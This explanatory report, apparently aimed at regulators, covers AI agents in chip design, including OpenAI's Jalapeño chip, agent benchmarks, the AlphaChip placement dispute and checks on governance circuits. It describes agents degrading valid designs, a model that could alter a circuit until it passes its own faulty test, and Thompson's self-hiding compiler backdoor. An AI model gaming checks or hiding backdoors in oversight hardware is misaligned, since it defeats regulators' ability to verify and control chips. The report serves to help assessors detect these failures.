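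AI's role in laying out larger parts is more mixed. Google has used AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system, to arrange blocks on its AI chips. Synopsys offers agents for analog layout and for the repeated adjustments that bring a design within its limits on power, speed and area. The Chinese start-up NovaSilicon reports that its specialised agents beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra in two tests, scoring 0.8154 against 0.7483 on analog layout and about 1.9 times as high on floorplanning. These figures come from 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6* (2026), a favourable article on the company.

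NovaSilicon's business model matters more to a regulator than its scores. The customer writes a specification, and NovaSilicon's engineers use AI agents to turn it into a layout. A chip firm that hired such a contractor could truthfully report that its own staff used no AI, so an assessor has to ask the contractors too.

### When an engineer approves and when an agent carries on

Suppose the regulator's counter loses its total when the power fails, contrary to the specification. A tool that proposes changes suggests a few replacement lines of RTL code. An engineer reads them, accepts or rejects them, and can explain the decision later. An agent that carries a design from specification to layout takes the specification from the engineer and returns a layout file. It writes the counter and its tests, runs synthesis, and rewrites the code if the circuit is too slow. It may repeat these steps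 many times without anyone reading the intermediate versions.

NVCell and PrefixRL don't fit this division. Nobody approves their individual moves, but each has one narrow task, and ordinary software can check the result. An engineer's approval therefore matters more when other checks could miss an error. It matters a good deal for the rule about power failures, which the automatic checks may not cover.

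*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, describes a progression from traditional design software through AI-assisted tools to agents. Synopsys uses a numbered scale for autonomy, given in a September 2025 release reprinted by I-Connect007. At L2, single agents perform individual steps, and at L3, several agents perform complex actions together. L4 is "dynamic flow optimization with adaptive learning", and L5 is autonomous decision-making. Synopsys (2026) announced in March that it was demonstrating an "L4" workflow for design and verification. A regulator could not tell from that label whether an engineer approved the RTL code, because the definition of L4 covers how the software adapts but not approval.

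Two chips designed with the same product could deserve quite different levels of trust, because the product's name would not show how much of the design work AI did on its own. AgentEngineer, for example, runs its workflows "with configurable checkpoints", according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer*. If the work pauses for review at these checkpoints, a customer who sets one after every change to the RTL code has a tool that proposes changes, while a customer who sets only one, before tape-out, has something much closer to an autonomous designer.

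General-purpose models may soon operate the same tools more directly. On 30 September, Synopsys and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). Huxiu reports that the companies want the model to run Synopsys's software, interpret the results and repeatedly revise designs to improve power, performance and area.

### What AI did on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño, an AI chip built to run trained models rather than to train them, is a useful test of how much a regulator could learn from public statements, because its designers have acknowledged using AI. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June, with samples already running in the laboratory, and reported that it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI attributed this speed to close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, and its own models.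 It said the models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process" but did not specify which parts.

How the companies divided the work is somewhat clearer. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and Broadcom contributed more specific knowledge. Silicon implementation normally includes much of the work from netlist to layout, so an assessor would need to question Broadcom as well as OpenAI. Neither company has published an account of which engineers reviewed the models' work.

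Huxiu reports that OpenAI's models explored alternative implementations, shortened the cycle between design and verification, and optimised arithmetic circuits, and that the final sign-off used standard design software. The use of standard software for sign-off would be reassuring if confirmed, because the models' suggestions would have gone through the usual checks before manufacture. But OpenAI's June announcement includes none of these details, and a regulator should ask for evidence of them. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to make some of the software for the finished chips 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as experts' hand-written versions. An assessor should distinguish this work on the chips' software from AI work on their circuits.

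The nine-month schedule is weak evidence of how much AI did. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time to design such a chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months, and notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing its own logic across customers' designs. The project may also have taken longer than nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team to tape-out. Compared with the usual time, a nine-month project saves nine to 15 months, but a 16-month project saves only two to eight. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much the models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", but that remark does not separate AI's contribution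 from Broadcom's.

### How often agents complete a design

Benchmarks count failures, which companies rarely announce. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) tested six agents on 24 digital tasks and nine analog ones. (Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as a sensor's voltage.) Each agent received a specification and had to produce a physical implementation, choosing the circuit's structure and the steps of the design flow itself. Wong recorded 396 runs, enough for each agent to attempt each task twice. Of the final submissions, 25.0% of the digital ones and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified.

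A design qualified only if it met functional, electrical and physical requirements together. Evaluators independent of the agents ran functional tests and physical checks on the submitted files. For digital circuits, they also analysed power and timing after layout, when the lengths of the wires are known. A circuit that computed the right answers could still fail if its signals arrived too late. For analog circuits, they ran simulations that included parasitics, the unwanted electrical effects of the wires and components.

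The agents failed for several reasons. They had trouble anticipating how a decision at one stage would affect another, as when a change to the circuit's structure produces a layout that is too slow. They also had trouble repairing faults that the tools had already diagnosed. Finally, agents sometimes reached a valid design, then made it worse or invalid by continuing to optimise it. This is another reason why an inspector's approval of an early version may not cover the final one.

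Wong also scored how efficiently the agents improved their designs. In simplified form, the score is

efficiency = share of checked versions that passed × average of the best verified quality so far,

where the average runs over all the processor time that the agent used. Suppose an agent has nothing valid for the first half of its run, then reaches a quality of 0.8 and stays there. The average is 0.4. If only half of its checked versions were valid, the score falls to 0.2. An agent does well by finding a good design early and not breaking it afterwards.

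Other recent benchmarks also show agents struggling. *AIChipBench* (2026), which is closer to the chips that regulators care about, gave four agents the initial RTL files for parts of AI accelerators and scored them on correctness and on power, performance and area. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 scored 25.0 and 24.5, while Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 scored 16.8 and 16.5. These are combined scores, so 25.0 does not mean that a quarter of the designs worked. The best agent scored 16.6% on a deliberately difficult benchmark that Nvidia and ChipAgents released in October, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

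Agents have nevertheless designed a complete processor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes an April 2026 paper in which a start-up gave its system a 219-word specification. The system designed a 1.48-gigahertz processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. It performs roughly as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The start-up tested the design in simulation and did not have it manufactured. One success does not show how often agents succeed, so this result is consistent with the low pass rates on benchmarks.

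A smaller design made by an agent has reached a factory. Zhang, Jie and Sun built an agent that turns an engineer's description into an input/output ring, the circuits that connect a chip to the outside world. On their benchmark, its rings passed both design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks more than 70% of the time. Paper Notes' *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* reports that one of the rings was part of a tape-out on a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind the processes used for leading AI chips.

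Dally still considers designing a GPU from a single prompt a distant goal, so a regulator can reasonably assume that engineers directed the overall design of any leading AI chip on the market in late 2026. The regulator can't safely assume the same about the governance mechanism. Petrie's proposed security block has about 40,000 transistors, probably fewer than the processor that agents designed from 219 words. An agent could have written all of a block that size even if people designed nearly everything around it.

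### Records that would settle the question

An assessor therefore needs records for the specific circuits the mechanism depends on. For the regulator's counter, the following would be enough to show whether an engineer used a tool or an agent worked alone.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| List of modules and their origins | Whether the firm designed the counter for this chip, reused it, bought it or hired a contractor |
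| Log of models, software versions, instructions and settings | Which AI tools worked on the counter and what they were asked to achieve |
| History of the RTL code, netlist and layout, with the author of each change | Which parts an agent wrote, and whether anything changed after review |
| Checkpoint settings and approvals, with names and times | Whether an engineer reviewed each change or only the final result |
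| Tests and their results, with the author of each test | Whether the agent that wrote the counter also wrote the tests that it passed |

Approval times matter as much as the approvers' names. An engineer who approved 300 changes in an hour had an average of 12 seconds for each, yet the log would still list every change as reviewed by a person. It also matters who wrote the tests, because an agent that misread the rule about power failures would probably write a test with the same mistake, and the faulty counter would pass.

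None of the public accounts from Nvidia, Synopsys and OpenAI includes records of this kind for a particular chip. Nvidia's account explains how its tools work, which helps an assessor decide what to ask. OpenAI promised a detailed technical report on Jalapeño, but it was to cover the chip's performance. Firms have reasons to keep design records secret, since a full history would reveal much of the design to competitors.

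Some of these records probably already exist but are private. Synopsys lists telemetry, memory and governance among Autopilot's functions, so a chip firm that uses the platform may already have a log of what its agents did. The Design & Reuse reprint does not specify what the telemetry covers or how long customers keep it. A regulator who wants these logs should ask for them before the design work begins, because a finished netlist does not show which lines of code an engineer read.

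## Judging a claim that AI lays out chips better than people

An assessor who obtains a chip firm's design records will find AI tools named in them, and may hear that these tools do better work than engineers. The claim of this kind with the most public testing is about AlphaChip, the reinforcement-learning system Google uses to place macros on its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google researchers wrote in *Nature* in June 2021 that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. Other specialists, including some at Google, have disputed this ever since.

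People arguing about AlphaChip tend to treat three questions as one: whether Google really uses it, whether it beats the alternatives, and whether outsiders can check. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip starts with an empty chip area divided into a grid and places the macros one at a time, choosing a grid cell for each. Other software has already grouped the far more numerous standard cells into clusters to keep the problem manageable. As *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, a conventional program then arranges the standard cells around the fixed macros and scores the result. AlphaChip adjusts its choices to improve the score.

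AlphaChip makes these choices with a graph neural network, an AI model for data made of linked items, in this case circuit components and the connections between them. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the network lets AlphaChip learn relationships between components that also hold on chips it has not seen.

The score has three parts. Wirelength estimates how much wire the layout needs, density measures how tightly the components crowd together, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. Lower is better for all three, so the reward is minus their weighted sum:

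reward = −(wirelength + *a* × density + *b* × congestion)

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego, set both weights at 0.5. Google published a run on Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, in which the three parts were 0.098, 0.511 and 0.868. With those weights, the reward was −(0.098 + 0.256 + 0.434) ≈ −0.79.

Measuring the wire exactly would mean routing the whole design after every attempt, which takes far too long. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, gives the usual shortcut, called half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). Draw the smallest rectangle around the pins that a wire has to connect, then add its width and height:

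HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

For pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. If the tool moved a macro so that the third pin sat at (1,2), the estimate would fall to 3 + 2 = 5. The program adds up the estimates for every connection on the chip. Doubling every coordinate would double every estimate, so the scale doesn't affect how two layouts compare.

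Before working on a new chip, AlphaChip trains on earlier ones (pre-training). For the *Nature* paper, this took 48 hours on 20 blocks (sections of a chip that engineers lay out as a unit), and the paper's six-hour figure excludes that time. Learning is slow because AlphaChip gets its score only after placing the last macro, so on Ariane it gets a single number as feedback on 133 decisions. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also criticises the method for learning too little from each attempt.

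The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with human engineers on five blocks. On timing, AlphaChip did better on all five when measured by the lateness of the slowest signal, but on only two when measured by the total lateness of all late signals. It used less wire on three blocks and less power on three. These results arguably justify the description "superior or comparable", but Google DeepMind would need stronger evidence to call AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman", as it does.

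### Early tests against older methods

One method to compare against is simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves, swaps or flips macros at random. It keeps changes that improve the score and, especially early on, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a layout that no single change would improve. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip beat this method. In 2022 a second group at Google, working with outside co-authors, gave annealing more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and compared it with AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits. According to Markov, annealing typically found better layouts in less time.

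Google declined to publish the second group's paper, *Stronger Baselines*. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) quotes an internal committee's judgment that the conclusions in *Stronger Baselines* were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie and Mirhoseini were the *Nature* paper's lead authors, and Dean was its most senior author. The three say they also gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

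Cheng and colleagues in San Diego, outside Google, tested the method in 2023. Google had released code in January 2022, but two parts of it were compiled into a form people cannot read, so the team worked out what those parts did and rewrote them. The team used three open-source processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in two manufacturing technologies. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* gives run times that Markov took from this work: 32.31 hours for AlphaChip, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's tool.

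The same article reports a comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who averaged wirelength over 18 designs. RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another, was the baseline, with a score of 1. Annealing scored 1.17 and Google's method scored 1.35, meaning Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce.

Markov combined the Google and San Diego studies and added objections to the *Nature* paper. Annealing can go back and shift a macro, while AlphaChip places each one once, and the coarse grid rules out some good positions. The paper did not give the number or sizes of the macros in its TPU blocks. AlphaChip's total lateness on Ariane varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was more than half the average, so a gain on a handful of blocks could easily be luck. The most serious complaint was that Google has never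 released the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment.

Markov's article contains no new experiments, and Markov is not a neutral reviewer. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, which the article does not disclose, and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the article, has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Kahng also has an interest, as a co-author of RePlAce. An assessor should probably count Markov's article and *Stronger Baselines* as one source and give more weight to the San Diego tests, which others can rerun.

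### Google's objections and a second round of tests

Goldie and colleagues deny that the San Diego team tested their method. They argue that the 2023 study left out pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chose unrepresentative chips. The San Diego team then redid the work with these objections in mind. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

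Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the San Diego team had not pre-trained AlphaChip. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, by a version that had never seen a game. On Ariane, AlphaChip took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. The San Diego team had a reasonable excuse in 2023, because Google had not released a pre-trained model and its instructions described results without pre-training as "comparable or better".

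Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues used it in their second round. On Ariane, in three technologies, it took about as long to reach a good layout as a model trained from scratch. Pre-training did help on a version of Ariane four times as large, where training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model succeeded. Annealing still produced a layout of that larger design with an estimated 12% less wire, and took 10 hours compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

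Google may still benefit more from pre-training than outsiders can, because its engineers can train AlphaChip on earlier versions of the block they are laying out. Markov accepts that this would be a valid use of the method. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar with variants of MemPool. Training converged with three or four variants but not with five or seven, and they do not know how much more computing power would have fixed this.

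Cheng and colleagues answer the objection about computing power less completely. In 2023 they ran 26 programs that collect experience for the AI model to learn from, where Google had run 512, and used eight GPUs where Google had used 16. In the second round they ran 256 collecting programs and still used eight GPUs, half of Google's number of each. They defend this set-up with a 2022 paper by Google's own researchers, which recommended using eight GPUs and indicated that extra collecting programs speed up training without improving the result. They also scored slightly better than Google's published result on Google's version of Ariane (0.761 against 0.787, where lower is better), which is good evidence that they were running the software properly.

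Goldie and colleagues examined the 2023 study's published training curves for four designs and found that two were still improving when training stopped and the other two had gone wrong partway through. In the second round, the San Diego team trained for up to 400 iterations, twice what Google's instructions suggest, and restarted most failed runs at least twice, but some still failed. In one case, two runs used the same design, machine and random seed, yet one settled on a good layout and the other never improved. A chip firm that relies on such a tool would have to keep the output file, because repeating the run might not recreate it.

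Whether the test chips were a fair choice is harder to settle. The 2023 designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested at lower densities. Markov replies that wirelength scales with the chip, so old designs still fairly test the most important part of the score. He is right about half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), but his argument does not cover congestion. For the second round, Cheng and colleagues added an academic 7-nanometre design kit and converted Google's 7-nanometre Ariane into a standard format. The converted file lacked the timing data needed for a full test, and none of the test designs reproduces a current TPU block.

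### What the second round found

The main comparison covered nine cases: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each at 45, 12 and 7 nanometres. The table compares four alternatives with AlphaChip using Google's pre-trained model. The figures are those Cheng and colleagues published for fully routed designs. The last column shows how much processing each alternative needed for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. AlphaChip needed 21,507 CPU-hours for that design.

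| Alternative | Less wire than AlphaChip | Less total lateness than AlphaChip | Processing for one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 896 CPU-hours |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.31 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2.64 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Under 12 hours of work |

Cadence's tool used 9% to 34% less wire than AlphaChip. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the BlackParrot run would cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. AlphaChip's best result was on timing, compared with annealing. The paper's text reports six AlphaChip wins out of nine, but its printed figures support only five.

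Either number is weak evidence, because timing results are noisy. When the team ran AlphaChip nine times on Ariane at 7 nanometres, without pre-training, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The amount of wire varied by only a few per cent, so differences in wire are fairly trustworthy. A win or loss on timing in a single case is unreliable. The human experts' nine wins out of nine are harder to attribute to chance.

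The reward may be part of the trouble, since it leaves out timing. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by score and compared that with how the finished designs ranked. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total lateness. When two of those layouts differed in score, the one with the better score had the better timing only about 55% of the time, since (1 + 0.09) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.55.

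Goldie and colleagues had already objected to a similar finding in the 2023 study. They noted that language models also train on a loosely related target, predicting the next word, and that the study covered only layouts with good scores. The second round was also limited to such layouts, and this does tend to weaken a correlation. But a designer would have to choose among those layouts, so a score that cannot rank them is of limited use.

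One criticism of AlphaChip, that it benefits from a starting layout made by a commercial tool, has not held up. In 2023 the San Diego team found up to 10% less wire when the software that groups standard cells was given such a layout. Markov accused Google of hiding this step. Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip itself is never given the starting layout, and that removing it made no real difference on a TPU block (wirelength was 5,133 without it and 5,176 with it). The effect disappeared in the second round, where Ariane layouts made without a useful starting layout had 3% to 7% less wire than the one made with it.

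Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial tools is a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts by their final quality without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. It also came first more often than the human experts. The test is well designed, arguably better than anything in the *Nature* paper. But Goldie and colleagues explain that standard licence terms forbid public comparisons with the vendors' tools, so outsiders cannot examine the layouts or find out which products lost.

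The blind study and the San Diego results could both be right. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks after training on other TPU blocks, but badly on designs unlike them. The age of the commercial tools probably does not explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues also ran the 2019 version of Cadence's tool on Ariane at 7 nanometres. Its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, though its timing was worse.

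### What Nature and the court decided

Kahng wrote a commentary introducing the *Nature* paper in the same issue, but withdrew it in September 2023. The retraction notice said that new information about the methods had changed his assessment. That month *Nature* also added a note to the paper, warning that its performance claims had "been called into question" and that the journal's editors were investigating.

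The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published their addendum, which described more of the method. Markov objects that the addendum mostly repeated earlier arguments and added results for only one more confidential block. *Nature* did not publicly explain why it removed the warning. Its decision counts against the allegations of misconduct, but does not show how AlphaChip compares with current tools.

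The legal case began after Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who had worked on *Stronger Baselines*, in March 2022. Chatterjee sued under California's whistleblower law and alleged fraud in the research, which its authors deny. A Google investigator declared under oath that Chatterjee had admitted suspecting fraud without having evidence of it. The court declined to dismiss the case because it found that Chatterjee had plausibly alleged retaliation. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court has decided whether there was fraud or whose layouts were better.

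### What outsiders can rerun

Google and its critics disagree about how much of AlphaChip is open. Goldie and colleagues say that every line of the reinforcement-learning method is available, and that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before releasing the code. Kahng told a conference in 2023 that Google had not released all the data or code needed to confirm its results, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Google has since released the pre-trained model but not the designs it was trained on. Outsiders can therefore run AlphaChip on a public chip, but they cannot repeat the *Nature* experiment or check whether any chip used to test the pre-trained model was also in its training data.

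The critics have faced the same complaint. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 study's 45-nanometre results and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues now publish all the code, scripts and data for the second round, and several outsiders, including one of the journal's reviewers, have reproduced its annealing results. That helps confirm annealing's scores but not AlphaChip's. As of November 2025, Cheng's team knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* paper's claims.

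Nothing published in 2026 seems to have settled the matter. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, said that using reinforcement learning to improve the core algorithms of chip-design software had not "really panned out", though Synopsys is a competitor. Researchers have meanwhile moved on to other methods. *EGGPlacer* (2026) lists the resources needed to train systems like AlphaChip, and to place macros one after another, as a major difficulty, and describes newer generative models that place all the macros at once. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* discusses learning the reward from experts' layouts, because a good layout depends on much more than wirelength.

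### AlphaChip in production

The evidence that Google uses AlphaChip is much better than the evidence that it should. Goldie and colleagues give dates and counts:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth TPU generation | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | March 2024 | 7 |

The total number of blocks on each chip is not given, so the share that AlphaChip laid out is unknown. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits AlphaChip with a role in four TPU generations. That page promotes a podcast about Ricursive, where Goldie and Mirhoseini now work on AI for chip design. Their work there gives them a commercial interest in AlphaChip's reputation.

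Markov does not dispute that Google uses AlphaChip, but he suggests this is because companies often use their own products even when better ones exist. He adds that most chips have blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, where a mediocre layout does little harm. Goldie and colleagues call the suggestion absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a research paper. They recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after the layouts measured better than those of human experts.

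The TPU design team's use of AlphaChip is some evidence that its layouts are good. A team responsible for an expensive chip would hardly accept layouts that ruined it, and this team accepted more of them with each TPU generation. But the layouts only need to be good enough, and the team might choose AlphaChip because it saves engineers' time, suits TPU blocks or comes with colleagues who can fix it. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaChip used less wire than the team's own layouts in three generations, which is more relevant than the number of layouts accepted. However, Google DeepMind does not compare AlphaChip's layouts with those from commercial tools or from annealing given the same computing power.

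MediaTek, a large Taiwanese chip designer, provides some support from outside Google. In September 2024 one of its senior vice-presidents announced that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up development of its most advanced chips. According to the endorsement on Google DeepMind's page, MediaTek combines the technique with "the industry's best practices". The method was therefore useful enough for another firm to build on, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the benefit came from AlphaChip rather than from MediaTek's additions or conventional software.

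### A disputed gain is not a security fault

A chip firm might tell a regulator that AI laid out the block containing the chip's operation counter, and that the same tool has already worked on three generations of chips. That history doesn't prove that the layout is better than an engineer's. To judge that claim, the regulator would need fully routed results for the same block from AI, engineers and a well-configured conventional tool. It would also need results from several runs of the AI tool, because the best of nine runs can be much better than the average.

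The regulator often will not need to judge the claim. If AlphaChip is worse than its rivals, the loss falls on Google, whose chips have longer wires and may run slower or use more power than they could. A bad layout could in principle make a counter miss a signal that arrives late, but the timing analysis at sign-off checks for late signals whether a person or an AI placed the macros. Neither Markov nor Cheng and colleagues allege that AlphaChip changed what a circuit does, and equivalence and layout checks can test for such a change even if nobody has settled which tool is best.

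Even a real gain in layout quality would not show whether a chip is secure. If the netlist contained a hidden way to reset the counter, an excellent layout would preserve it. AlphaChip's reward also has no term for the distance between Petrie's off-switches and the circuits they control, so a regulator who relies on those switches has to measure that distance in the finished layout.

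## Checking the design files for errors and hidden changes

An assessor who suspects that a placement tool altered a circuit can compare the finished layout with the netlist that engineers approved beforehand. Placement only moves blocks, so the gates and connections should be the same in both. RTL code written by AI is harder to check because it defines the logic. If an agent writes a licence circuit from one paragraph of English, that paragraph is the only earlier description of the circuit, and no program can prove that the circuit matches it.

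For each step that AI performed, the assessor should ask whether a computer can compare the result with an approved earlier version of the design. Synthesis, placement and routing all start from such a version. New RTL code does not, so someone has to state separately what the circuit must do, and every later check depends on that statement.

### One licence rule and four checks

A toy example is a chip with the rule "no valid permit, no computation". Each permit allows three clock ticks of computing. The chip stores its remaining allowance in a two-bit register, which can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a signal called *run* switches on the arithmetic circuits whenever the allowance is above zero. The RTL code mistakenly subtracts one from the allowance at every tick, even when the allowance is already zero. Two bits cannot represent −1, so the register wraps round to 3. The chip pauses for one tick,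 computes for three more without a new permit, and repeats this cycle forever.

Engineers usually start with simulation. They feed chosen inputs into the design, and a program called a scoreboard compares the outputs with a reference model's predictions. If every test loads a new permit before the old one runs out, the toy chip passes them all. Random inputs can also miss rare bugs. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *QiMeng-TheoremV* that the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A billion random tests would have had roughly a one in ten chance of finding it.

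*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs a clean simulation can miss. The team had an AI model insert 564 one-line bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Of these, 241 passed every test the team ran. That number overstates the problem because some were duplicates, some made no difference to the circuit's behaviour, and some changed behaviour that the tests never exercised. After the team removed these and a few that its tools could not handle, 68 bugs remained that changed the circuit's outputs during the tests and still passed.

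The scoreboards left some behavior unchecked. For example, the one for a pulse generator discarded any pulse whose period differed from the expected one, so it never examined the pulses that a timing bug would affect. OpenTitan's developers normally run these tests with more random seeds than the team did, so their runs might catch some of the 68.

Equivalence checking covers every input, but it only tests whether two descriptions of a circuit behave the same way. The software searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. Suppose the RTL code turns *run* on when either bit of the allowance is 1, and the synthesis software builds this from a different set of gates. The checker can prove that the two versions agree for all four values of the register. But it will also pass a netlist that reproduces the subtraction mistake in the RTL code. Engineers sometimes edit a netlist by hand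 late in a project, so the comparison should use the final netlist and the approved RTL code.

Layout-versus-schematic software identifies transistors and wires from the drawn shapes in the layout, builds a netlist from them, and compares it with the netlist the engineers intended. It would detect the error if someone had connected *run* to the wrong wire. The subtraction mistake would pass again because it was already in the intended netlist.

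A property proof tests the design against the rule itself. An engineer writes the rule as a statement about signals, and a program called a model checker considers every state that the circuit can reach after it starts. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. An obvious first attempt for the toy chip is:

*At every tick, if run is on, the allowance is above zero.*

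The model checker proves this, because it is true of the faulty chip. The chip nevertheless computes forever on one permit, so the engineer has proved the wrong thing. A better property is:

*If the allowance is zero and no valid permit arrives, the allowance is still zero at the next tick.*

Now the model checker finds the mistake and prints the counterexample: allowance zero, no permit, allowance three.

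Even the better property depends on the definition of "valid permit", which needs its own properties covering the signature and the permit number. Somebody must also show that no arithmetic circuit can work while *run* is off. A property can also hold trivially. For example, "When a permit expires, the chip halts" is true of any chip whose permits never expire. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues guard against this by requiring the tool to show that the condition in each property can occur.

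| Check | What a pass proves | What it assumes | Would it find the toy mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The design and the reference model agreed wherever the scoreboard compared them | The model is right and the tests include the situations that matter | Only if a test lets a permit run out |
| Equivalence checking | The RTL code and the netlist behave the same for every input | The RTL code is right | No |
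| Layout versus schematic | The layout has the netlist's components and connections | The netlist is right and the software recognises the shapes correctly | No |
| Property proof | The design has the stated property in every state it can reach | The property expresses the rule, and the mathematical model matches the circuit | Only with a well-chosen property |

### When AI writes both the design and its tests

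Writing good properties is slow, so engineers may want a language model to derive them from the RTL code. If the code is faulty, the properties can be wrong too. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) gives an example with an adder for three single bits, which should carry a 1 whenever at least two of its inputs are 1. The faulty version leaves one input out of the carry calculation, so it is wrong in two of the eight possible cases. A language model wrote 14 properties from the faulty code, and only five of them were true of the correct adder. An engineer who repaired the circuit and trusted the other nine would have wrongly concluded that the repair had introduced an error.

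*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a trade-off in when to write properties. Properties written before any RTL code exists are more independent of mistakes in the code, but harder to connect to particular signals and clock ticks. Properties written afterwards fit the signals better but may repeat the mistakes. A sensible compromise is to take the required behaviour from the specification and only signal names and similar details from the code. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) goes further with a system that generates RTL code but writes its tests from the specification alone, without seeing that code.

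Keeping the code away from the test writer does not help if the same model misreads the specification twice. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misunderstands one sentence in 20. If the designer and the test writer make their mistakes independently, both will misunderstand about one sentence in 400, possibly in different ways. If one model does both jobs and always misunderstands the same sentences, the rate of shared mistakes could be as high as one in 20. That risk is a good reason to have a person, or at least a different model, write the properties for a licence circuit.

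Tests written by AI can also be wrong when the design is right. In a case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), one model wrote a circuit and its test, but the correct circuit failed because the test contained a wrong expected value. The model fixed the value in the third round of repairs, and the circuit then passed all 132 samples. If the system had allowed fewer than three rounds, it would have thrown the correct circuit away. It would have been worse if the model had changed the circuit until it passed the faulty test, because the final record would then have shown no errors.

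### Tools that corrupt what they build

All these checks rely on software. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson argued that reading a program's source code cannot show that the program is safe if the tool that translated it is corrupt. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run.

In Thompson's example, the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password that opens any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this trick, so Thompson added a second one. The compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both tricks whenever someone compiles it. The author can then delete both tricks from the source, and every new version of the compiler will still contain them.

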